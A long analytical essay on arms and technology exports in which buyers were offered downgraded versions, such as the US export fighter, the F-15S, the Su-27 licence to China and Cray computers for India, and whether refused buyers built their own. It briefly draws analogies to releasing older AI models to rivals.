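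Iraq's main problem was the risk of losing its arms supply. After Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Soviet Union restricted arms shipments until early 1981 to show its disapproval. Iraq bought from other suppliers during the war, including China and France, and in the late 1980s it tried to assemble T-72s at home under the name "Lion of Babylon". The project looks more like an attempt to secure supplies than a response to poor quality, since Iraq set up a factory to make more of the same tank. But the project relied on imported parts, which were cut off by the embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

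The weakness of Iraq's tanks became obvious only in 1991, when its T-72 crews reportedly hit American M1 Abrams tanks without destroying any. They were firing ammunition that the Soviet army by then used only for training. Better rounds would have helped, but the Americans also had thicker armour, better night sights and far better-trained crews. Neither Syria nor Iraq could properly judge how much its weapons had been downgraded until it fought an enemy with modern ones.

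### Soviet nuclear aid to China

Unlike other buyers, China wanted to learn how to make the weapons itself. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses newly opened Chinese and Russian archives to trace how much help China received and why. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was initially reluctant to share nuclear technology because doing so could have eroded Soviet military superiority within the socialist bloc. But in 1954 he agreed to help China with civilian nuclear energy, because he wanted Mao Zedong's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. Mao intended from the start to build a weapons programme on this help.

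In August 1956 China asked for comprehensive help with missiles to carry its future bombs. Moscow offered some basic training and places for 50 students. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the missile programme, was "very disappointed", and told colleagues in October that China would go ahead with or without Soviet aid. His staff estimated that under the Soviet plan China would need seven or eight years before it could begin missile research and production. They proposed preparing an independent programme while continuing to negotiate.

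A second offer, in March 1957, added five specialists and two R-1 missiles, which were copies of the German V-2 from the Second World War. This is the closest Soviet parallel to offering a future rival an older AI model. China accepted but was still not satisfied, and it carried on with its own missile work. It had started setting up its missile organisation in the spring of 1956, months before it asked Moscow for help, so the offer did not cause that work. At most, the poor offer persuaded Nie to plan for doing without the Soviet Union.

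Khrushchev became much more generous to China after June 1957, when senior colleagues tried to remove him and Mao backed him. In October the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help China with uranium enrichment, plutonium, warhead design and missiles, and to give it a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Chinese defence officials agreed that the offer met all of their country's needs. China still did not scale back its own programme, because the agreement was a plan for building that programme.

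Relations soon soured. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. The Chinese ambassador had already told a Soviet official in 1955 that Mao believed China could lose 100 million people or more in an American nuclear attack and keep fighting, according to documents published by the Wilson Center. China also failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. In June 1959 the Soviet Union decided not to send the model bomb, and by August 1960 the last of its nuclear advisers had gone home. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

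By then Soviet aid had already given China much of what it needed. Soviet specialists helped find and mine uranium and build a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator). The physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived in May 1957 with about a dozen colleagues to teach at China's main nuclear institute. Shen and Xia report that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The second figure is so large that it probably includes technicians and other staff, but the expansion was clearly enormous.

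Some of China's expertise came from the West. Qian Sanqiang, whom some call the father of the Chinese bomb, spent more than a decade in France before returning in 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile academy, had trained in the United States. China would probably have built a bomb eventually without Soviet aid, but it is hard to believe it could have done so by 1964.

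The withdrawal slowed the programme. Many projects stalled because the designs were unfinished, the equipment had not arrived or nobody in China knew how to complete them. *The Defence Horizon Journal's Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that in April 1960, even before the last advisers left, China had to concentrate on enriched uranium instead of plutonium, mainly because the plutonium plant was so far behind.

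The Soviet withdrawal probably delayed China's bomb by a modest amount. Shen and Xia estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had each needed five to seven years to get from basic nuclear research to a weapon. China tested its bomb seven years after the 1957 agreement, with Soviet help for less than three of those years. With full support, it might have finished a year or two earlier.

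Mao was determined to build the bomb before the Soviet Union withdrew its help, although many Chinese histories present the bomb as the result of self-reliance after the Soviet betrayal. China began recruiting overseas nuclear scientists in 1946, and Nie had already prepared to proceed without Soviet help in 1956, when the Soviet Union was still a friendly supplier. Shen and Xia think that the withdrawal may have reinforced Mao's determination, and resentment may well have made officials work harder and made it easier for them to justify the expense.

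Moscow could pressure Egypt, Syria and Iraq by withholding spare parts and ammunition, because their weapons would gradually stop working without them. It had no such leverage over the physicists Vorobyev had taught, who went on to train others after the Soviet advisers left.

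## Did buyers accept reduced-capability fighter jets?

According to Suvorov, Soviet sellers presented their export weapons as the latest equipment. In 1980, the United States instead publicly invited companies to develop an export fighter less capable than its own best aircraft. Two companies spent about $1.25 billion between them, but only Singapore placed an order, and it later switched to the full version of the same aircraft. But Saudi Arabia bought 72 reduced-capability American fighters in the 1990s.

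### Carter's export fighter

The United States had already exported a weaker fighter successfully for two decades. Northrop's F-5 was light, cheap and easy to maintain. *Northrop's F-20 Tigershark* (Bessette, 1986) counts more than 2,300 exported, including about 900 given as military aid. The F-5 was less capable than the fighters the US Air Force would have used in a war, but few buyers objected. For many, it was their first jet fighter, and the only alternative was a second-hand American aircraft that was harder to keep flying.

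In May 1977 President Carter, who saw the growing arms trade as a threat to world peace, restricted American sales. The United States would no longer be the first to introduce an advanced weapon into a region, and companies could not develop advanced weapons solely for export. NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand were exempt, and Israel had special status. For other buyers, the rules left a gap between the ageing F-5E, the latest F-5, and the F-16, a much better fighter that General Dynamics was building for the US Air Force.

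In January 1980 the administration made an exception to fill that gap. The announcement, quoted in Corbett's *Dilemmas and Decisions in US Security Assistance Policy*, invited companies to develop an "intermediate" fighter with a cost and performance between those of the F-5E and the F-16. Officials hoped the aircraft would discourage countries from asking for the F-16 or buying an advanced fighter elsewhere. It was to be good at air defense, have limited range and bomb load for ground attack, and be hard to upgrade without American approval. The government would not pay for its development or guarantee any sales. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that too few countries would want it.

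General Dynamics entered the F-16/79, an F-16 with an older engine, the J79. Northrop entered the F-5G, which replaced the F-5E's two small engines with a single modern one. *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987) reports that Northrop's chief executive had asked for 80% of the F-16's capability at half the cost. The thrust figures below come from that study, and the rest from *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986).

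| | F-5E | F-5G | F-16/79 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust (lb) | 10,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| Empty weight (lb) | 9,683 | 11,100 | 17,000 | 15,500 |
| Maximum external load (lb) | 7,000 | 7,000 | 15,200 | 20,450 |
| Combat radius (nautical miles) | 120–650 | 300–360 | About 400 | 500 |
| Top speed (multiple of the speed of sound) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Over 2.0 |

Combat radius depends heavily on what an aircraft carries, so those figures are only a rough guide. Still, the older engine clearly made the F-16/79 a worse aircraft. It was heavier than the F-16, had 28% less thrust, and could carry about a quarter less. But it was almost as fast, and in some respects it performed better at high altitude. The changes hurt ground attack more than air defence, which was close to what the policy intended.

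Northrop risked far more money than General Dynamics. General Dynamics spent about $50 million, and one of its vice presidents later told Congress that the company had expected a limited market at best. Northrop and its subcontractors had spent about $750 million by the end of 1983 and $1.2 billion by the time Northrop gave up.

By June 1980 the State Department had allowed the companies to make presentations to 15 countries, including Pakistan, Jordan, Venezuela, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and Switzerland. The number of approved countries eventually rose to 42. General Dynamics alone flew more than 100 demonstration flights.

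### How the full F-16 reached other buyers

The policy could work only if the United States kept the F-16 off the export market. But Carter had already agreed to sell it to Israel and South Korea, and Pakistan had refused to accept anything less as part of an American aid package. President Reagan, who took office in 1981, kept the export fighter policy but replaced the rest of Carter's restrictions with case-by-case decisions. Within a year his administration had agreed to sell F-16s to South Korea, Pakistan and Venezuela.

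Pakistan had good reason to refuse the F-5G. The Soviet Union had invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979, so Pakistan wanted aircraft immediately, and nobody had yet built an F-5G. Pakistan also bargained hard. In late 1982, after securing the F-16, it resisted taking the aircraft without the most advanced American electronic-warfare equipment (used to detect and jam enemy radar). According to Corbett, Washington gave way the day before Pakistan's president arrived on a visit.

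The case for selling F-16s to Venezuela was weaker. Officials cited Soviet-made MiG-23s in Cuba, but Bessette thinks the real purpose was to reward a friend in the region. Venezuela had tested the F-16/79 before asking for the full F-16. Jordan turned down the F-5G in April 1982, and an official at its embassy said the country had to look for "quality rather than quantity".

Under a policy adopted in 1983, the United States offered Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates the weaker export fighter first, with an assurance that they could get a more advanced aircraft after learning to operate the export model. This resembles a staged release of AI models, in which a recipient gets an older model now and a newer one later. The Gulf states would not buy the export fighter, according to Corbett, and several countries in the region bought French or British aircraft.

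Singapore came closest to accepting the F-16/79. *Singapore to get advanced fighter jets*, a 1985 newspaper report, says the country had agreed to buy eight. The United States then announced it would sell 12 full F-16s to Thailand, which faced MiG-23s based in Vietnam. Singapore then requested and received the full version as well.

Northrop responded to the competition by adding a new radar and other modern electronics to the F-5G. In November 1982 it persuaded the Pentagon to rename the aircraft the F-20, so that it would no longer sound like another F-5. Bessette judged that the F-20 matched the latest F-16s in many respects, at a much lower price. Martin and Schmidt were more sceptical. The F-20 had 10–15% less range than the F-16 and carried fewer weapons, and Northrop based its reliability claims on about 1,500 test flights by carefully maintained aircraft. Two of the three F-20s crashed,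 killing their pilots, though investigators did not blame the aircraft.

Northrop finally tried to win over foreign buyers by selling the F-20 to the US Air Force. In 1985 it offered 396 of them at $15 million each, including support, when the F-16 cost about $18 million. General Dynamics countered with a stripped-down F-16 for $13.5 million. In October 1986 the Air Force decided to modify F-16s it already owned, and Northrop cancelled the F-20 two months later.

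### Why buyers held out

William Schneider, the State Department official responsible for arms sales, told Congress in March 1984 that neither export fighter had sold since the policy began, while more than 1,100 fighters of other types had. The most important reason he gave was that many countries rejected the export aircraft because the US Air Force did not fly them. Some countries also thought the published design limits made the aircraft second-rate, and foreign competitors offered good aircraft on easier credit.

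The records best support another explanation, that buyers expected to get the F-16 if they waited. Singapore was willing to buy the F-16/79 until its neighbour was offered something better, although the F-16/79 itself had not changed. Other governments could see that holding out worked. By 1984 Washington had turned down six countries' requests for advanced fighters and offered them the export aircraft instead, but it later cleared four of them to buy the F-16. Martin and Schmidt think some countries would probably have bought the F-20 if the restrictions had lasted longer.

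Jordan's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because opposition in Congress made an F-16 sale to Jordan unlikely. But Jordan did not reject the F-20 completely. In late 1982 it discussed buying 36 to 40 aircraft, until the threat of opposition in Congress ended that sale as well. Later it was willing to buy the F-20 only if the US Air Force or another large customer bought it first.

That condition supports Schneider's point about the Air Force. A large American order would have assured Jordan that Northrop would keep making the F-20 and its spare parts. The Air Force had promised to support foreign F-20s even if it flew none itself, but buyers may have doubted that this would last. Northrop had its own reason to stress the issue, since it wanted an Air Force order. The Air Force had never planned to use the F-5 in combat either, but it flew some to imitate Soviet fighters in training,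 and this seems to have been enough to reassure buyers.

The evidence that buyers worried about their standing is less direct. Kelly argues that once Washington had sold the F-16 to some countries, others asked for it to find out whether they were equally valued allies. Australian Aviation's *Update* asked at the time why a country should settle for a "detuned" F-16 when so many others had bought the real one. The F-5 had also been weaker than America's best fighters, but no official document had described it that way. Carter's officials had to define the new aircraft publicly to make an exception to their own rules, and the F-20 kept the label "intermediate" long after Northrop had improved it.

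The comparison with the F-5 may exaggerate the importance of the label, however. Washington gave many F-5s away, and their buyers had few other choices. The F-20 would have struggled under any label, because by the 1980s France was selling advanced fighters, and a recession and falling oil revenues had left many countries short of money. In 1981 Northrop expected countries to buy 3,000 fighters in the F-20's class by the end of the 1990s. By 1986 the Pentagon agency that managed arms sales expected the market to be only about 200 over the next five years.

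A country's standing probably mattered most, because each exception made the next refusal more insulting and harder to defend, and so exceptions spread. IBM could sell its fast printer to any customer who paid the full price, so nobody had to take the slow one as an insult. But Washington decided country by country who could have the F-16, so each refusal implied a judgement about the country as well as its needs.

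The sellers also had little reason to withhold the F-16. General Dynamics made both versions, and by demonstrating the F-16/79 it introduced many air forces to an aircraft very similar to the F-16. The Air Force recovered about $745,000 of its development costs on each F-16 sold abroad. Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, admitted to Congress that the government could discourage exports of advanced fighters but could not force anyone to buy the substitute.

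### Why Saudi Arabia bought the F-15S

Saudi Arabia had long bought American fighters with restrictions. When it bought its first F-15s in 1978, the Carter administration assured Congress that the planes would lack the bomb racks and extra fuel tanks that would have made them more dangerous to Israel. Opposition in Congress blocked another sale in 1985, and the Saudis bought 72 Tornado combat aircraft from Britain instead.

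In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 72 F-15S fighters to Saudi Arabia. The F-15S was a reduced version of the F-15E, which the US Air Force used for long-range attacks on ground targets. The two aircraft had essentially the same airframe. The main known difference was the radar, which gave Saudi crews a less detailed picture of the ground than American crews had. Accounts of the sale also describe simpler electronic-warfare equipment and a less capable pod for aiming weapons.

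These changes limited the aircraft's usefulness in a war with Israel, but it was still one of the best strike aircraft in the Middle East. That was probably good enough for a Saudi government worried mainly about Iran and about Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in 1990. Saudi crews already flew F-15s, and spare parts were likely to remain available because the US Air Force flew F-15s too. Saudi Arabia also relied on American forces for protection, so its own aircraft did not have to deal with every threat.

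Saudi Arabia also could not easily hold out for the F-15E. Congress had shown that it would block sales it considered dangerous to Israel, and no other Arab state had been allowed to buy the full version. Israel got a more capable version a few years later, but the Saudis could not expect Washington to treat them as it treated Israel.

Saudi Arabia accepted the downgrade, but only for a time, and it does not fully meet the standard for satisfaction used here. It ordered 72 Typhoon fighters from Britain in 2007, and it had no fighter programme of its own to cut back. In 2011 it agreed to buy 84 new, more advanced F-15s and to upgrade its remaining F-15S aircraft to match. Their radar and electronic-warfare equipment was in some respects more modern than that on the US Air Force's F-15Es at the time.

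### The F-47 and the Saudi F-35

President Trump revived the idea of an openly weaker export fighter in March 2025, when he announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the US Air Force's next advanced fighter. He said allies might be able to buy versions toned down by about 10%, and that this made sense because they might not always be allies. Later that year, the Air Force said it expected the first F-47 to fly in 2028, so any export version is probably many years away.

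Trump repeated the mistake of the "intermediate" label by telling possible buyers that they would get something worse, and made another by giving doubt about their future loyalty as the reason. This gives buyers reason to worry about spare parts and software updates too, since a seller preparing for the end of an alliance might also stop supplying them. The remark may not lose Boeing many customers if nobody else offers a comparable aircraft, but it gives allies a reason to look for one.

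Trump took a different position with Saudi Arabia in November 2025, when he said he would sell it the F-35, the most advanced fighter the United States exports. With the Saudi crown prince beside him, he said that Israel would prefer the Saudis to get a reduced version, but that he thought both countries deserved the best. American officials reportedly said soon afterwards that the Saudi aircraft would be less capable than Israel's. Israel can fit its F-35s with its own weapons and electronic-warfare equipment, and American law requires the government to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours.

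A quiet downgrade spares the buyer some embarrassment, and the Saudis may accept it for the same reasons they accepted the F-15S. The announcement shows only what the United States was prepared to offer, and disagreement over the details could still hold up a sale. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates suspended talks on buying F-35s in December 2021, partly because of American restrictions on how it could operate them. It had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France earlier that month.

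### The conditions for accepting less

The F-5, the F-15S and Singapore's original order suggest that a buyer will accept a weaker fighter if it sees no realistic way to get the better one. Offers to neighbouring countries matter as much as offers to the buyer. Singapore changed its mind because of what Washington had offered Thailand. A seller therefore has to refuse the full version to a group of similar countries, and keep refusing when one of them faces an emergency or a presidential visit is approaching.

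The weaker aircraft also has to be good enough for the war the buyer expects to fight. The F-5 could fight the older MiGs that the Soviet Union was then exporting, and the F-15S outclassed most of what Iraq and Iran could fly. Jordan doubted that the F-5G would meet its needs, and the promise of lower running costs did not make up for that.

All of these buyers were American allies or partners. Saudi Arabia could accept a less capable radar partly because it expected American aircraft to help defend it, and a rival could not count on that help.

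## When buyers were offered less, did they build their own?

Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, China and India all built their own products after a foreign seller refused them something or held back important parts of it. The first four had aircraft industries, and India had engineers who could build a computer. But most of the five had begun work before the refusal, and only Taiwan clearly cut its programme when better imports arrived. Saudi Arabia had no fighter programme to cut back when it bought the F-15S.

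### Taiwan

By the late 1970s Taiwan needed to replace its F-5s and older F-104s. It wanted either the F-16 or the export fighter that became the F-20, which Northrop had designed partly with Taiwan in mind. China objected to both. In January 1982 the Reagan administration decided to sell neither, and offered to let Taiwan keep assembling F-5Es instead. That August it issued a joint statement with China that limited American arms sales to the island.

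Taiwan began full development of its own fighter, the Ching-kuo, in May 1982, with a lot of American help. General Dynamics advised on the airframe, though American export rules limited its advice to the initial design. Garrett, an American engine company, set up a joint venture with Taiwan's state aircraft maker. The radar was adapted from the one General Electric had developed for the F-20. Taiwan could not buy the powerful engines that American fighters used, so it used two small engines from a family that Garrett had developed for business jets.

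The Ching-kuo first flew in May 1989, and the air force received its first aircraft in 1992, ten years after the refusal. Its radar was about as good as the early F-16's at finding aircraft flying below it, and it could carry a Taiwanese missile that could hit targets too far away to see. Its main weakness was a lack of power. A 1985 design review found that it would miss its performance targets, so the engineers had to increase thrust by 10%. Mechanical faults also caused two crashes before full production began.

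In September 1992, the month he announced the F-15S sale, President Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16s. France then sold it 60 Mirage 2000-5 fighters. Taiwan cut its planned order for the Ching-kuo from 256 to 130, which roughly doubled the development cost per aircraft. It also dropped a plan for a more powerful engine, which might have fixed the aircraft's main weakness.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a good import shrinking a domestic programme, though the evidence is imperfect. Some accounts date the cut to Taiwan's own fighter programme to 1991, before either foreign sale. If they are right, Taiwan must have been anticipating the imports or saving money for other reasons. Some accounts blame the defence budget, but that is compatible with the imports playing a part, since paying for 210 foreign fighters would have left much less for domestic ones.

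Taiwan's F-16s were A and B models with updated electronics, while the US Air Force had already moved on to the newer C and D. They were still better than anything Taiwan's own factories could make, so Taiwan ordered fewer of its home-built Ching-kuo fighters.

The programme shrank but did not disappear, as one would expect when imports arrive after the factory has opened. Taiwan completed the 130 aircraft and has built no new fighters since 2000. It kept enough engineers to upgrade the Ching-kuo between 2011 and 2018 and to turn it into a jet trainer, which first flew in 2020. It has also had to wait a long time for imports. It ordered 66 new F-16s in 2019 and received the first in March 2025.

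Taiwan had built a fighter mainly because it could not buy one. When it could, most of the reason for the programme went away.

### Japan

Japan wanted to build its own fighter even though the United States was eager to sell it one. In the mid-1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the Reagan administration argued that Japan should import F-16s. Japan had already made American F-15s under licence, and its engineers had spent years researching flight controls, composite materials and advanced radar for a fighter of their own. After long negotiations, the two governments agreed to develop a modified F-16 together, called the FS-X.

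Earlier agreements to make the F-16 abroad released only the data needed to produce, operate and maintain it. Under the FS-X agreement, Japan would also get some of the design data, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, a 1990 report by Congress's auditors. In return, the United States would receive, free of charge, any technology that Japan derived from the F-16, including a method for making composite wings. This amounted to a grant-back clause of the kind Choi describes, which two allies could hope to enforce. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* puts the American share of the work at 40% of a development budget of about $1.2 billion.

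The United States refused to give Japan the source code for the F-16's digital flight controls. The F-16 is deliberately unstable, which makes it agile, so a computer has to correct its flight continuously. Without the source code, which is the version of the program that engineers can read and change, Japan could not adapt the program to an aircraft with a different shape and had to write its own. The United States also limited access to the source code for other electronics and to data on designing and making the engine.

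According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), American officials doubted that Japan could write the flight-control software and saw it as the only serious technical obstacle to a successful first flight. Japan had planned that flight for late summer 1995, and the aircraft flew on 7 October. The refusal must have cost Japan money and taken up engineers' time, but it did not stop the project, and it gave Japanese companies experience in one of the hardest parts of fighter design.

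The aircraft entered service in 2000 as the F-2. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1996) describes how a minimally modified F-16 became a world-class aircraft that Japanese industry had largely developed itself. The F-2 was the first fighter in service anywhere with an active electronically scanned radar, which steers its beam using many small transmitters instead of moving the antenna. It was also very expensive and still used an American engine. Japan built only 98, including four prototypes.

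Japan continued to study a fighter of its own even after better imports became available. It ordered the F-35 in 2011, the year F-2 production finished. Lorell (1995), in *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment*, had expected Japan to develop its next fighter entirely at home, but Japan chose partners and in 2022 merged its project with a British and Italian one. Meanwhile, its arms imports rose by 76% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and 95% of them came from the United States, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms deliveries.

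Japan could afford both imported aircraft and domestic aircraft work, and it had reasons for each. The imports gave it the best available aircraft quickly, while the domestic work kept its engineers employed and reduced its dependence on American decisions. Nothing suggests that Japan would have stopped the domestic work if it had been given access to the flight-control code.

### South Korea

President Kim Dae-jung announced in 2001 that South Korea would develop its own fighter. Ten feasibility studies followed, and development did not formally begin until 2010, with Indonesia as a partner. South Korea later agreed to buy 40 F-35As from Lockheed Martin, which promised as part of the deal to share 25 technologies to help with the Korean fighter.

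In 2015 the American government refused to let Lockheed share four of the 25 technologies: an active electronically scanned radar like the F-2's, an infrared sensor, a targeting pod and a radar jammer. These do most to determine which aircraft sees and shoots first. It approved the other 21, which included helmet displays and controls for refuelling in the air. The buyer was an ally that hosts American troops, yet in Choi's terms the United States withheld the core technology and transferred the rest.

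South Korea developed the four technologies itself. Its Agency for Defense Development and Hanwha Systems completed a radar in 2020, five years after the refusal. The fighter, now called the KF-21, flew in July 2022, and the first production aircraft entered service on 22 September 2026. The air force has ordered 40 of the first version, which mainly fights other aircraft, and expects another 80 with a wider range of weapons by 2032.

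The radar has a reported range of more than 200 kilometres and uses gallium nitride, a modern material that lets it transmit at high power. It is a success for a country that had never put such a radar into a fighter, though nobody outside the programme can say how well it would resist American or Chinese jamming. The aircraft falls between the F-16 and the F-35. Its shape makes it harder to detect, but it carries its missiles partly or wholly outside the body, where they reflect radar waves. A version that carries them inside is still only planned. The engines are an American design.

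Washington had less power over the KF-21's missiles. When it delayed permission to fit American ones, South Korea fitted the European Meteor and IRIS-T instead. Washington gave its approval after that work was complete. A seller with competitors can lose business by waiting, and may not win it back.

South Korea went ahead with its own fighter, the KF-21, even though the F-35 was a better aircraft and it had the F-35 years earlier. This was partly because the KF-21 was to replace old F-4s and F-5s, and the F-35 would have been an expensive substitute for those. The last feasibility study had also accepted that a Korean fighter would cost more per aircraft than a foreign one, but justified it by the benefits to the country's defence and high-technology industries, which no import could provide, however good it was. South Korea had even used its F-35 purchase to obtain technology for the KF-21.

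SIPRI reports that South Korea's arms imports fell by 54% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, partly because it now makes more of its own weapons. The United States still supplied 93% of the arms South Korea imported.

### China

Russia's arms sales to China in the 1990s came closer to supplying a rival than any other major arms sale. The two countries were not exactly rivals then, but Russia had reason to be careful. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the two countries normalized relations only in 1989. China had also long wanted to make all its own weapons.

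China had already tried building fighters without foreign help. In 1961, after withdrawing its technicians, the Soviet Union licensed China to make the MiG-21. It supplied three complete aircraft and 20 kits, but not all the technical documents. The Chinese copy, the J-7, flew in 1966, but the government did not approve it for serial production until 1979. Engineers also enlarged the MiG-21 design to make the J-8. *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) concludes that China's most advanced aircraft in this period were obsolete as soon as they left the factory.

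After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Western governments stopped selling China weapons, and China turned to Moscow for a modern fighter and the ability to make one. Russia's arms industry badly needed customers and offered the Su-27SK, the export version of a fighter that had entered Soviet service in 1985. China received 12 Su-27s in 1992 and 24 in 1995–96, and later deliveries of two-seat trainers brought the total to about 78.

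In 1996 Russia licensed the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation to assemble 200 more Su-27s, under the name J-11, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. China could not export them, and it had to buy the engines, radar and other electronics from Russia, which would keep it dependent. According to Saunders and Wiseman, the head of the Sukhoi design bureau negotiated the deal without Moscow's approval and presented it to the government afterwards, which suggests that a state that wants to control what a rival learns also has to control its own companies.

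Shenyang learned quickly. Russian technicians had to rebuild its first two aircraft because the workmanship was so poor, and it assembled only five in three years. By 2002 the quality was high, and by late 2004 it had delivered 95 aircraft from 105 kits. It was also making more of the parts itself. Russia did not object and began sending smaller kits.

Then China broke the agreement by developing its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese radar, electronics and eventually engines. Chinese officials said that the Su-27 no longer met the air force's needs. This was partly true, since the electronics were dated and Russia had been slow to improve them, but China was still flying many much older aircraft. Russia cancelled the remaining kits, and the J-11B entered service in 2007.

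Chinese industry sources said about 90% of the J-11B's parts and systems were Chinese designs. They may have exaggerated, because from 2008 Russian authorities caught several people trying to smuggle Su-27 spare parts into China. The aircraft was still a great improvement on the J-7. In 2011, Saunders and Wiseman judged it roughly equal to fighters then serving in the most advanced air forces, although they put China's military aircraft industry as a whole 15 to 20 years behind. By 2026 Shenyang had built about 440 J-11s of all versions, more than 300 of them after the Russian kits ended.

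Engines were much harder to copy than airframes. A jet engine's turbine blades have to survive extreme heat and stress for thousands of hours, and an engineer can measure a blade without learning how the maker cast it. Engines were hard to reproduce even with the seller's help. In the mid-1970s Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to produce its Spey engine. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that people expected production to start within about ten years, but the line did not produce home-grown engines until 2013.

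China therefore kept buying Russian engines after it had stopped buying Russian kits. Its imports of the AL-31F, the Su-27's engine, grew from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011. The first production J-11Bs also used the AL-31F. The Chinese alternative, the WS-10, took twice as long to reach full thrust, and reliability problems grounded one of the first regiments that flew with it. Holderness and colleagues estimated in the early 2020s that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

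China has since become much less dependent on Russian engines. Later J-11Bs use the WS-10, and so do newer Chinese fighters such as the J-20, a stealth aircraft that entered service in 2017. A more powerful engine, the WS-15, flew on a J-20 in 2022 and is now in early production. By keeping engine production to itself, Russia preserved some leverage for about two decades after the first Su-27 sale. It did not use this leverage to make China respect the licence, and kept selling engines in large numbers, presumably because it needed the money.

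Better imports had shrunk Taiwan's programme, but they did not shrink China's. Between 2000 and 2004 China bought about 100 Su-30s, which were more advanced than the Su-27. During the same years it developed the J-11B and, with Israeli help, a separate fighter, the J-10. When Russia finally sold China the still better Su-35 in 2015, China bought only 24. China used imports to fill gaps until its own aircraft were ready, much as the build-or-buy example predicts for a buyer that fears a cut-off.

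In 2000, under American pressure, Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system called Phalcon to China, after its prime minister had promised China's president that the sale would go ahead. China then developed its own. A prototype crashed in 2006, killing 40 people, 35 of them technicians on the project. By 2011, however, at least four of the new radar aircraft appeared to be in service. Outside analysts thought they were probably inferior to the Phalcon.

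China's arms imports fell by 72% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, according to SIPRI. China is now the world's 21st-largest importer, outside the top ten for the first time since 1991–95. SIPRI attributes the fall to China's growing production of its own weapons. Russia's need for weapons in Ukraine may also have left it with less to sell.

The Su-27 sale probably sped up China's development of its own fighters. China built poor fighters during three decades of isolation, but good ones within about 15 years of receiving a modern aircraft to study. The sale was not the only cause. The Cultural Revolution had badly damaged industry during the isolation, and China later had a fast-growing economy, Israeli advice and a large espionage effort. But it is hard to see how Shenyang could have gone from badly assembled kits to the J-11B in under a decade without Russian tooling, documents and instructors.

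### India and the Soviet Union

India received an openly weaker version of a supercomputer. In the mid-1980s, it asked for an X-MP/24 from Cray Research, the American company that then made the world's fastest supercomputers. India wanted the machine for weather forecasting and university research, but the United States worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and offered the X-MP/14 instead. The X-MP/14 had the same amount of memory but one processor instead of two.

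India accepted the smaller machine and used it to forecast the monsoon, but it also funded a domestic programme, creating the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in November 1987. The centre's engineers could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so they linked many cheap ones to work on parts of a problem at the same time. At a supercomputing show in Zurich in 1990, their prototype came second to an American machine among those tested. They completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

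The PARAM took less than four years, compared with about a decade for each of the fighters. India could move so fast because it bought the hardest part, the processors, from abroad. They were British chips that anyone could order. On paper, a large PARAM was faster than the Cray that India had wanted, but its linked processors lost a lot of time waiting for one another, and programs written for a Cray needed major changes to run on it.

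American controls loosened in the 1990s, and India could import faster machines while it kept developing the PARAM series. But it did not become a leading maker of supercomputers. In November 2025 its fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 188th in the world and ran on Nvidia chips. The limited offer and the difficulties before it helped create a lasting research centre, but did not make India independent of foreign suppliers.

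The Soviet Union faced tighter controls because an American-led group of Western countries restricted sales of advanced computers to the Communist bloc. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, the most successful family of large business computers. Some prominent Soviet scientists wanted to develop domestic designs such as the BESM instead. Copying appealed mainly because it would let Soviet users run the huge library of programs already written for IBM machines.

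Smugglers brought in an IBM System/360 through Poland, and Soviet-bloc engineers spent about five years working out how it operated. By then IBM had replaced it with the System/370, so they obtained one and started again. The Soviet Union and its allies eventually made more than 15,000 compatible computers. Their factories and ministries could use these machines, but copying could never let them catch up, because the engineers could not start copying a computer until IBM had finished it.

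Engineers in the Eastern bloc also had trouble making the parts. They treated an inch as 25 millimetres instead of 25.4 when they spaced the pins on their chips, so the chips did not fit Western equipment and the bloc could not sell them abroad.

Copying may be only partly to blame for the Soviet lag. Rival ministries had left the computer industry in disarray before the first copies appeared, and the domestic alternative also fell behind. The Soviet Union introduced the BESM-6, its best-known original design, in 1968 and was still producing it 19 years later.

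### Failed programmes

All these projects produced something that worked. Historians write less about projects that failed, so these cases make it look easier than it is for a refused buyer to build its own.

Not all attempts to build domestic alternatives succeeded. In 1971 China's military leadership ordered work on about 27 new types of aircraft, when the country's factories could barely produce copies of Soviet designs from the 1950s. Shenyang abandoned a light fighter from that period, also called the J-11, because China could not obtain a suitable engine. South Africa, under a United Nations arms embargo, spent years on a fighter called the Carver and cancelled it in 1991. Pakistan began a supercomputing programme in the 1980s after the United States refused to sell it a Cray, but never produced a machine as well known as India's PARAM.

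Other states kept building their own weapons without replacing their imports. India has made combat aircraft for decades, but SIPRI notes frequent long delays in its domestic production. India was still the world's second-largest arms importer in 2021–25, and had ordered or planned to order up to 140 combat aircraft from France.

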